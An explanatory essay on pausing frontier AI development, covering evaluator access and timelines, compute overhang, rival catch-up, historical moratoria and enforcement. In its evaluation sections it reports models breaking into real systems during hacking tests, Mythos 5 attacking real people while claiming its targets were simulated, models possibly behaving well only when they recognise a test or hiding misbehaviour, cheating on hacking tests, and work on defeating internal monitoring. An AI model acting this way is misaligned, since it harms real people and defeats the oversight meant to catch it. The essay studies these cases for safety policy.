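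Evaluators have gained much more access over the past year without a pause. In October 2025, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage its work, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its assessment of the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those two months. By October 2026, six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

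Even preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents a company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as severe.

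That search also shows how much computing power an evaluation can use. Evaluators usually limit how much a model may use on each task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A pause in training would free many chips for this work, but the company would still have to make them available to evaluators, and it could provide some without pausing.

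None of these evaluators can compel a company to do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol results as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It added that it had not changed any conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

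Governments can provide the authority for evaluations while development continues. Mowshowitz supports Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena would not require a halt to training. A pause might make legislators act sooner, but it might also make the problem look less urgent.

### How long real evaluations take

Outside evaluators often get only a few days with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with help from an AI model, lists the published access times. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and eight days with its predecessor. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. These cases may not be typical, because companies often don't publish access times. Most of them fall short of the 20 business days listed as appropriate for most serious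 risks in the EU's code of practice.

The shortest tests can leave important questions unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

UK AISI's investigation of its July incident shows what a longer study can add. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. The institute contained the problem within about an hour and published its *Incident Report* a week later. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those ten runs, out of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

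These counts did not explain why the model had attacked. The institute built simulated copies of the test and examined how models reasoned in them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They published these findings on 23 October, 87 days after the institute noticed the incident.

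XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less in the replays because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested. Three months of work produced a good account of one model's behaviour but did not settle whether its successors were safer.

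METR's study of research speed at Anthropic lasted 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. It began before Anthropic announced employee-like access in mid-October, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. But the study is the best evidence so far of what evaluators can learn from inside a company. Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially. Five days after METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for a doubling, though it may have been about to do so anyway.

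The next table compares some of these studies.

| Study | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pre-release test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks | A low-risk improvement, in line with the trend |
| METR, attempts to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring | 3 weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, wider search after its July disclosure | 41 days until publication | A fourth break-in |
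| METR, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, research speed at Anthropic | 78 days | Progress about twice as fast as before |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, behaviour of Mythos 5 | 87 days from discovery | Attacks despite saying that they would harm real people |

### What 14, 75 or 180 days would have added

A 14-day wait includes ten working days, more than three times what UK AISI had with Opus 4.6. That is enough for a standard set of tests like METR's two-week study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, if evaluators get the model on the first day. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts how its own researchers use a new model, but does not by itself give outsiders any time with it. Two weeks would also have been too short for METR's work on the monitoring systems, and UK AISI could have counted the attacks in that time but not explained them.

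A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, is nearly as long as the two deepest studies took. Evaluators could have completed most of either study before the company used the model to build the next one. That would be a real improvement, because evaluators now report their findings late. METR warned that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed an early threshold, but the warning came 113 days after that date, partly because METR did not begin its study until four weeks into that period. Even with a 75-day wait, the warning would have come too late to affect how Anthropic used those models.

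In 180 days, evaluators could investigate a failure, the developer could try to fix it, and the evaluators could test the model again. Two studies as long as UK AISI's would take 174 days and leave six days for the fix, but the second would probably be faster because the simulated tests would already exist. Six months would also be long enough to build and time some of the very long tasks that METR's test set lacks.

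A wait of this length would do little to solve the hardest problem, which is detecting a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release test because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which more days with the finished model would not provide.

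### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In July 1974, biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

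Seven months later, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the moratorium began. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. Local committees checked the work, and NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

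This system worked, but it rested mostly on expert guesses about the danger. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed about a year after Asilomar to create a suitably weakened strain of bacteria. Scientists did not directly test one of the main fears until the late 1970s, when they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened its rules as such evidence accumulated.

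The moratorium therefore produced rules and institutions quickly, but most of the evaluation came afterwards, while research continued under precautions. The local committees still exist, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the early experiments. But the danger turned out to be small, so the absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the system would have caught a large one. The system's reporting rules later failed. After a volunteer died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH learned that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

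### The gain-of-function funding pause

The second precedent lasted much longer and achieved less. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 NIH projects, though the agency later exempted ten of them.

The government used the time to study the risks. A consulting firm wrote an analysis of more than a thousand pages, but had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review framework.

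Under the framework, a department panel reviewed proposals likely to create more dangerous versions of viruses that could cause a pandemic. But the panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and reviewed just a handful over the next several years. NIH staff decided that a US-funded project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the framework, so the panel never considered it. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the standard for referring a project was too vague. In May 2025, a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy.

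This pause lasted more than five times as long as the one before Asilomar and left a weaker review system. The comparison is not entirely fair, because virologists disagreed more deeply about whether the research was worth doing. But the system's main defects were a vague threshold and reviewers who depended on others to refer cases to them, and another year of pausing would not have fixed either.

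Embedded evaluators could end up in a similar position. They have more access than the panel did, but the company decides how much. It redacted most of the evidence behind METR's findings on research speed, though METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Governments and companies could write those standards without stopping any training run.

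### What carries over to later models

One objection to an early pause for evaluation is that the tests will soon be useless. METR's task set supports this objection, since it gave a usable estimate in November 2025 but a nearly meaningless one in June 2026. In July, UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If evaluators had spent six months of 2025 perfecting such tests, they might have gained only a few extra months of reliable results.

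People who favour early pauses can reply that methods, staff and access rights last longer than any particular test. The biological precedents support this. NIH soon revised its rules for individual experiments, but the local committees and the practice of matching precautions to risk survived for decades. UK AISI had already built simulated copies of the July test, so it could run newer models through them. Evaluators who have worked out which records to request from a company should also need less time with the next model.

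Old tests remain useful for finding problems in new models longer than they do for showing that those models are safe. If a model attacks people in a realistic simulation, that is evidence of a problem even if the model says it thought the people weren't real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it that way. If the next model behaves well in the same simulation, it may only have recognised the test. This matters to a developer deciding whether to save its pause for later, because that decision requires evidence that the model is safe.

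Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and a company is most likely to want to revoke access when the findings would hurt the company. A law guaranteeing access would make this part of the reply much stronger.

A single early pause of 75 days would also use about two-fifths of a six-month pause budget. Evaluators can reduce the time they need by starting before the model is finished, since embedded evaluators can observe its training and talk to the people building it. If they have studied the records and prepared their tests by the day training ends, 14 days could be enough to run the tests, and the developer could save the longer pause for a result that nobody understands.

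## What happens when a pause ends

Under most proposals, developers who pause will eventually resume. By then they will have more chips and better algorithms than when they stopped, and they may be able to make up months or years of missed progress in one step. Researchers call this stored potential a compute overhang.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than the largest so far and leave everything else alone.

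1. Chip plants and data centres that are already under construction keep opening. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip plant takes about two years, and that the largest data centres take two to five. Most of the chips that will exist a year from now therefore depend on decisions that companies have already made.
2. Companies use the new chips to serve customers, but can switch many of them to training later.
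3. Researchers keep improving algorithms through small experiments.
4. Nobody trains a larger model, so nobody learns how one would behave.
5. When the ban ends, a company can combine all the new chips and better algorithms in a single run.

If the computing power a developer can afford for one training run grows *g*-fold a year, the first run after a pause of *T* years could be *g*^*T* times as large as the last run before it. With *g* = 4, it could be twice as large after six months and 16 times as large after two years.

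Four separate six-month pauses build up the same total overhang as one two-year pause, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But developers release it in four separate doublings, and evaluators can study a new model after each. If, for illustration, the danger of a jump grew with the square of the number of doublings, one jump of four doublings would be 16 times as dangerous as a single doubling, while four separate doublings would be four times as dangerous in total. Overhang is therefore mainly an argument against long pauses.

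The value *g* = 4 matches the historical record. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2022 finding that the computing power used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown about fourfold a year. A value of 4 may be too high for the next few years, since Epoch AI expects growth to slow as data centres take longer to build. But a company can also gain computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

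### Whether the jump would be that large

In the 2023 debate, Barnett warned that capabilities might jump almost overnight when a pause ended, and that a longer pause would produce a bigger jump. He noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition had halved about every nine months. At those rates, a developer with a fixed budget could do the equivalent of 3.3 times as much training each year as the year before.

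Belrose also expected a temporary pause to make later progress more sudden. Another participant agreed that this would happen if governments stopped development and then removed every limit, but said nobody was proposing that. He wanted a stopgap that would last until permanent international rules replaced it. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that the rules would follow. Both were right, because the size of the jump in progress depends on what replaces the pause, and the people who start a pause may not be in charge when it ends.

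Investment is the first reason to doubt the simple formula. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) models a pause that makes AI progress five times slower and initially cuts training spending by 90%, although cheaper computing power then restores some of the demand. It estimates that the S&P 500 index of large American companies would immediately fall by between about 19% and 36%, depending on the scenario. It also includes scenarios where compute grows by 40% or 80% a year, far below the historical fourfold growth. These are one essay's assumptions, but they show how much the jump depends on investors.

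Investors would probably react much less to a short pause. A company has little reason to cancel a data centre that will open in 2029 because of a six-month halt in 2027. Even in a long pause, companies would keep buying chips if they could use them to serve customers. The pause that Lifland and colleagues suggest as a first step would allow this by requiring companies to use all their computing power for outside customers. This makes a pause cheaper but also preserves the overhang.

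Better algorithms add to the jump. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If computing power also grows fourfold in a year, effective computing power grows 14-fold, with algorithms accounting for nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If a ban on large training runs did not slow research, that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate.

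The next table shows how much the assumed growth rate matters.

| Yearly growth | After 6 weeks | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (weak investment) | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 4 times (computing power at its historical rate) | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 14 times (computing power and algorithms) | 1.4 times | 3.7 times | 196 times | About 540,000 times |

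The last figure is not a forecast. Researchers who cannot train large models will find it harder to improve them, and an algorithm that works in a small experiment may fail in a large run. Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms *A*, and algorithms improve at the rate

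d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. If developers halve the growth of computing power for both training and experiments, the growth of time horizons therefore halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute in much the same way in both families, as their model predicts, but they do not consider the result decisive. Their model also rules out rapid progress from AI researchers who need few extra chips, the possibility that worries many supporters of a late pause. If they are right about experiments, a cap on all research compute would shrink both parts of the overhang,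 while a ban on large runs alone would do little to shrink either.

The history of other technologies provides little evidence that progress would jump dramatically after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found that overhang was uncommon. Land speed records showed it partially, and the US Navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not. The comparison with AI is weak because people put little effort into some of these technologies, whereas AI companies would be waiting with full data centres.

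### How much of the delay survives

An overhang also lets developers recover some of the time they lost. Gan models the period between the automation of coding and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. This period lasts 18 months if nobody pauses. In the model, computing power quadruples each year, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. His equations give the following results when developers stop all capability research for a total of twelve months.

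| Pauses | Period ends in | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | None |
| Twelve months at the start | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Four pauses of three months, evenly spread | Month 25.2 | 7.2 months |
| Twelve months, starting in month 12 | Month 27.3 | 9.3 months |

Developers make up less of the delay from a late pause because they have less work left in which to catch up. This advantage of a single late pause doesn't depend on how useful the last model is to researchers. But in every case, most of the twelve months are still available for safety work, even if the final date is delayed by only five months.

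Gan also considers a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. A twelve-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% without a pause, by 4.7 percentage points. Developers wait with a relatively harmless model and then spend less time with each of the dangerous ones because they have extra computing power. A twelve-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because developers wait with a more dangerous model.

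So in this model an overhang can *reduce* risk. But the model assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about overhang believe a fast gain is more dangerous, because evaluators and safety staff cannot keep up. Gan acknowledges that his result could reverse if they are right.

### Rivals who catch up during the pause

If only the leading country pauses, its rival continues development. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States paused. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China would have less to copy once the United States stopped.

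Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Suppose copying closes a share δ of the capability gap each month, and the rival gains *u* times as much from copying as from its own research when the leader halts. At steady speeds, the rival catches up in

ln(1 + *u*) / δ months.

With *u* = 3.9 and δ = 13%, that is about 12 months for a rival that starts six months behind. Gan chose his numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, so his result does not independently confirm that estimate.

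His equations also suggest that a leader can recover from a short pause. When it resumes at its old speed, the gap widens again, because a rival close behind has less to copy. Suppose the leader pauses four times, for three months each, with six months of full-speed work between pauses. After the fourth pause it still has about 41% of its original capability lead, whereas a single twelve-month pause would use up the whole lead. So if most of a rival's progress comes from copying, a pause budget based on lead time is larger when developers split it into several shorter pauses. A rival that responds by doing more of its own research would remove much of this advantage.

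When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but it becomes easier to close in secret. In Gan's example, a rival that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. Because computing power keeps growing, a rival that breaks it after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that breaks it after two years needs 5.7.

Better algorithms also help developers with few chips. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the paused frontier in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith notes that progress might be slower during a pause, but it might also be faster if AI did more of the research.

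### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows what can happen when rivals pause without agreeing how to resume. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September because the United States and Britain had continued. It stopped after two more tests in early November.

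The three governments had each promised to pause nuclear testing, with no treaty and no inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It had prepared in secret and exploded a bomb two days later. On 30 October it tested the largest nuclear weapon ever detonated, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April.

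| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |

Governments rushed to test before the moratorium as well as after it. The number of tests doubled in 1958, when officials could see that a halt was coming. From 1959 to 1962, governments conducted 252 tests, an average of 63 a year. That is slightly more than in 1957, so by that measure the pause had almost no lasting effect on the pace of testing.

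The side that prepared during the pause also gained an advantage when the pause ended. Soviet engineers had dozens of tests ready, while the United States conducted only ten in the rest of 1961. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that an open society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen. An AI company would have the same difficulty keeping its training staff ready through a long pause, although keeping its chips ready would be easier.

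The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, partly because the governments could not agree on inspections, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban ended most radioactive fallout, but weapons development continued underground. A ban on large training runs could similarly push AI developers towards post-training and small experiments.

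The comparison fails in three important ways. A nuclear test mostly checked a weapon that engineers had already designed, whereas a training run creates the system that people worry about. Fear and stored designs drove the burst of tests in 1961 and 1962, and there was no equivalent of computing power quadrupling each year. Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that rivals may race when a pause collapses, but poor evidence about how far AI capabilities would jump.

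### Rules for restarting

A pause can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a safety condition, or in stages, with permission given for each limited step. It can also end unexpectedly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways a ceiling on computing power might disappear, including a court ruling, a change of political mood and a "Sputnik moment" that makes a government fear its rivals. It recommends planning from the start for what will follow the ceiling, such as safety audits of training runs or a limit that rises gradually.

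| Restart rule | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | Work resumes even if nobody has fixed the problem | Pauses of weeks or a few months |
| Safety condition | Developers have to solve the problem first | The pause may never end, or may release the whole overhang at once | A specific fault that people can repair and check |
| Stepwise permission | Evaluators see each new model before the next step | Someone must be able to refuse, many times | Pauses of a year or more |

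A fixed end date suits a short pause because the overhang is small. At the historical rate, computing power grows by about 5% in 14 days and 17% in six weeks, so a complicated restart procedure would not be worth the time. Developers can also set an earliest end date and keep the option to extend the pause, as Anthropic did with its pretraining delay.

A safety condition worked reasonably well for OpenAI's stop in September 2026, when staff had a known gap in the network controls to close and test. But a safety condition alone is a poor way to end a two-year pause. Evaluators would have gathered their evidence from models at the old frontier, and the first new training run could be 16 times as large, before counting better algorithms, so even excellent evidence about the old models might be of little use in judging the new one.

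Stepwise permission deals with this by raising the limit gradually. After a pause of *T* years, if the limit rises *k* times as fast as computing power normally grows, on a logarithmic scale, developers need *T*/(*k* − 1) years to reach where they would have been without the pause. For example, if computing power normally doubles every six months and the limit doubles every three, catching up after a two-year pause would take two years. But governments would have to adjust the limit for better algorithms. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, a training run with the same computing power as the last one before a two-year pause could be about 12 times as effective.

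In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan suggests another way to use the overhang. A lab that normally uses half its computing power for capability research could resume after a one-year pause using only an eighth. Because its total computing power would have quadrupled, the lab would follow its old schedule exactly one year late and could use the rest for safety research and serving customers. The extra chips would then be a benefit, provided someone stops the lab from using them to go faster.

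Lifland and colleagues would also replace a pause with lasting limits. After the initial halt, they would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. Later, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it. They worry that unused chips would be "dry tinder" if an international agreement collapsed, so their plan includes a scheme for mutually assured destruction of computing power.

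Competition from rivals complicates any rule for ending a pause. Lifland, who favours an immediate pause, wants the United States to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then to go as slowly as it can without losing. Carlsmith similarly allows for safety standards to change if unapproved projects are catching up. Such exceptions may be unavoidable, but they let developers resume for reasons unrelated to whether the next model is safe.

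Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture one large pause after which the race resumes unaltered. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If computing power kept quadrupling each year, developers could use 1,024 times as much of it when the pause ended. That increase amounts to five fourfold steps, and a 75-day evaluation after each would add up to just over a year. Anyone planning a long pause before transformative AI should therefore reserve enough time for a series of short pauses after the long one.

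## Who could start and enforce a pause at the chosen time

Developers who save their whole pause budget for the end need someone who can start the pause within weeks of a warning and keep it going while every participant has a strong reason to leave. That could be one company, the leading companies together, one government, or several governments that check on each other. A pause that covers more of the world's developers can last longer but needs more institutions.

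### One company

A company can pause tomorrow without a law, a treaty or an inspector, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Its lead limits how long it can pause, and Amodei estimates that limit at a few months at most. It can repeat pauses of a few weeks, but it can probably pause for several months only once, because after a rival has overtaken it, a further pause would no longer hold back the most capable model.

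Willison (2026) quotes a different rule from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow AI research, and would rather open it up. But a second lab could use the top model to build a better one. The frontier would then keep moving as the labs took turns in the lead, so the rule would spread power more widely but do little to pause development.

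In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. If only companies can start a late pause, the people choosing when to pause will be those who lose the most money by stopping.

### The leading companies together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be "good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up. According to Quartz, they had in mind a coordinated mechanism for leading developers and governments. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints their pledge that the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, would help build the systems that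 a credible pause requires.

Employees across the industry made a similar request on 28 July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement has since grown to 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI have officially endorsed it.

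The signatories differed in what they expected from it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

The company leaders went further in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that four of them endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the 12th. Amodei published his essay in the morning, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the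 tech industry* (2026), while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

If Meta didn't take part, the other leading American companies could pause only until Meta caught up. If all of them took part, they could pause until China caught up, which Lifland and colleagues estimate would take about a year.

On 29 September, Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

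- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the Accord creates no legal duties and commits nobody to slow down, which is probably part of why Zuckerberg could sign it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". In a pause, the auditors and board committees could confirm that a company had stopped, but someone else would have to order it to stop.

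#### Why companies might keep a promise to pause

Game theory gives one reason to expect companies to observe a series of pauses more reliably than a single one. Suppose each company gains 3 units when all of them pause, 1 when all of them race, and 5 when it races while the others pause. If anyone cheats, everyone races from then on. With a probability *p* that there will be another round, a company does at least as well by pausing when

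3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is at least one half. If the prize for cheating is 20 units instead of 5, *p* has to be at least 89%.

In this model, a company that cheats during a single late pause has nothing to lose, because there is no next round. The gain from cheating is also largest then, because the next AI system may be transformative. A series of pauses has the same weakness at the last pause, but companies are more likely to keep cooperating if nobody knows which pause will be the last. All the numbers in the model are invented, and the argument works only if companies can detect cheating.

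#### Antitrust law

US antitrust law generally lets a company slow down on its own, even if its rivals do the same, but it is much more likely to prohibit an agreement among competitors to produce less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

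Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow safety talks. Altman thought OpenAI could start safety work without one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share methods for testing models at fairly low legal risk, but a joint pause requires them to agree on when to stop training and for how long. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring the pause would largely avoid the antitrust risk, since the companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement among themselves.

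#### Regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the September statements were either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June call.

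Anthropic's pretraining delay is some evidence against Sacks's suspicion, because the company acted alone, though it may not have given up much. The suspicion is also little help in judging whether a rule is good, since a self-interested company can still propose one that makes people safer. But it is a reason for officials to set the thresholds themselves, because a company that helped write the rule could choose a test that delayed its rivals more than itself.

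### One government

The US government could stop every American developer at once, including those that refused to join a voluntary pause. It would have about a year before China caught up. A permanent law would also let officials order a second pause without new negotiations.

The US lead over China could grow. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip export controls and copying American models. A larger lead would let the United States pause alone for longer, but the same measures could make a joint pause with China harder to negotiate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new US limits on AI chips as a test of the two countries' improved relations after their November summit.

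Several people have proposed giving the government power to halt development. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a training run, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and international methods for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". These proposals differ greatly in how easily officials could start a pause. Sanders would have Congress impose it directly, while Amodei would have an agency follow a set procedure for each dangerous model.

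Trump has rejected a slowdown because he believes it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. A president with that view would be unlikely to order a late pause, even if Congress gave him the power.

Legislation is also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If Congress waits for the last model before transformative AI, it has little chance of passing a law before the transformative model arrives. It would have to pass the law years earlier and leave only the order to stop for later.

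An agency also needs enough expert staff to know when to give that order. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body. That is about 0.3% of the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September.

### Several governments

A pause that all the leading countries observe could last for years, because no participant would lose its lead by stopping. The main limits would be secret projects, algorithms that need fewer chips, and how long the participants remain willing to continue. Governments could repeat such a pause fairly easily if a permanent body ran it, but without one they would have to negotiate each time.

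*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full version, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty with low limits on computing power. The treaty would halt dangerous capability gains while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

In September, Amodei described several agreements less ambitious than a complete halt. He thought governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

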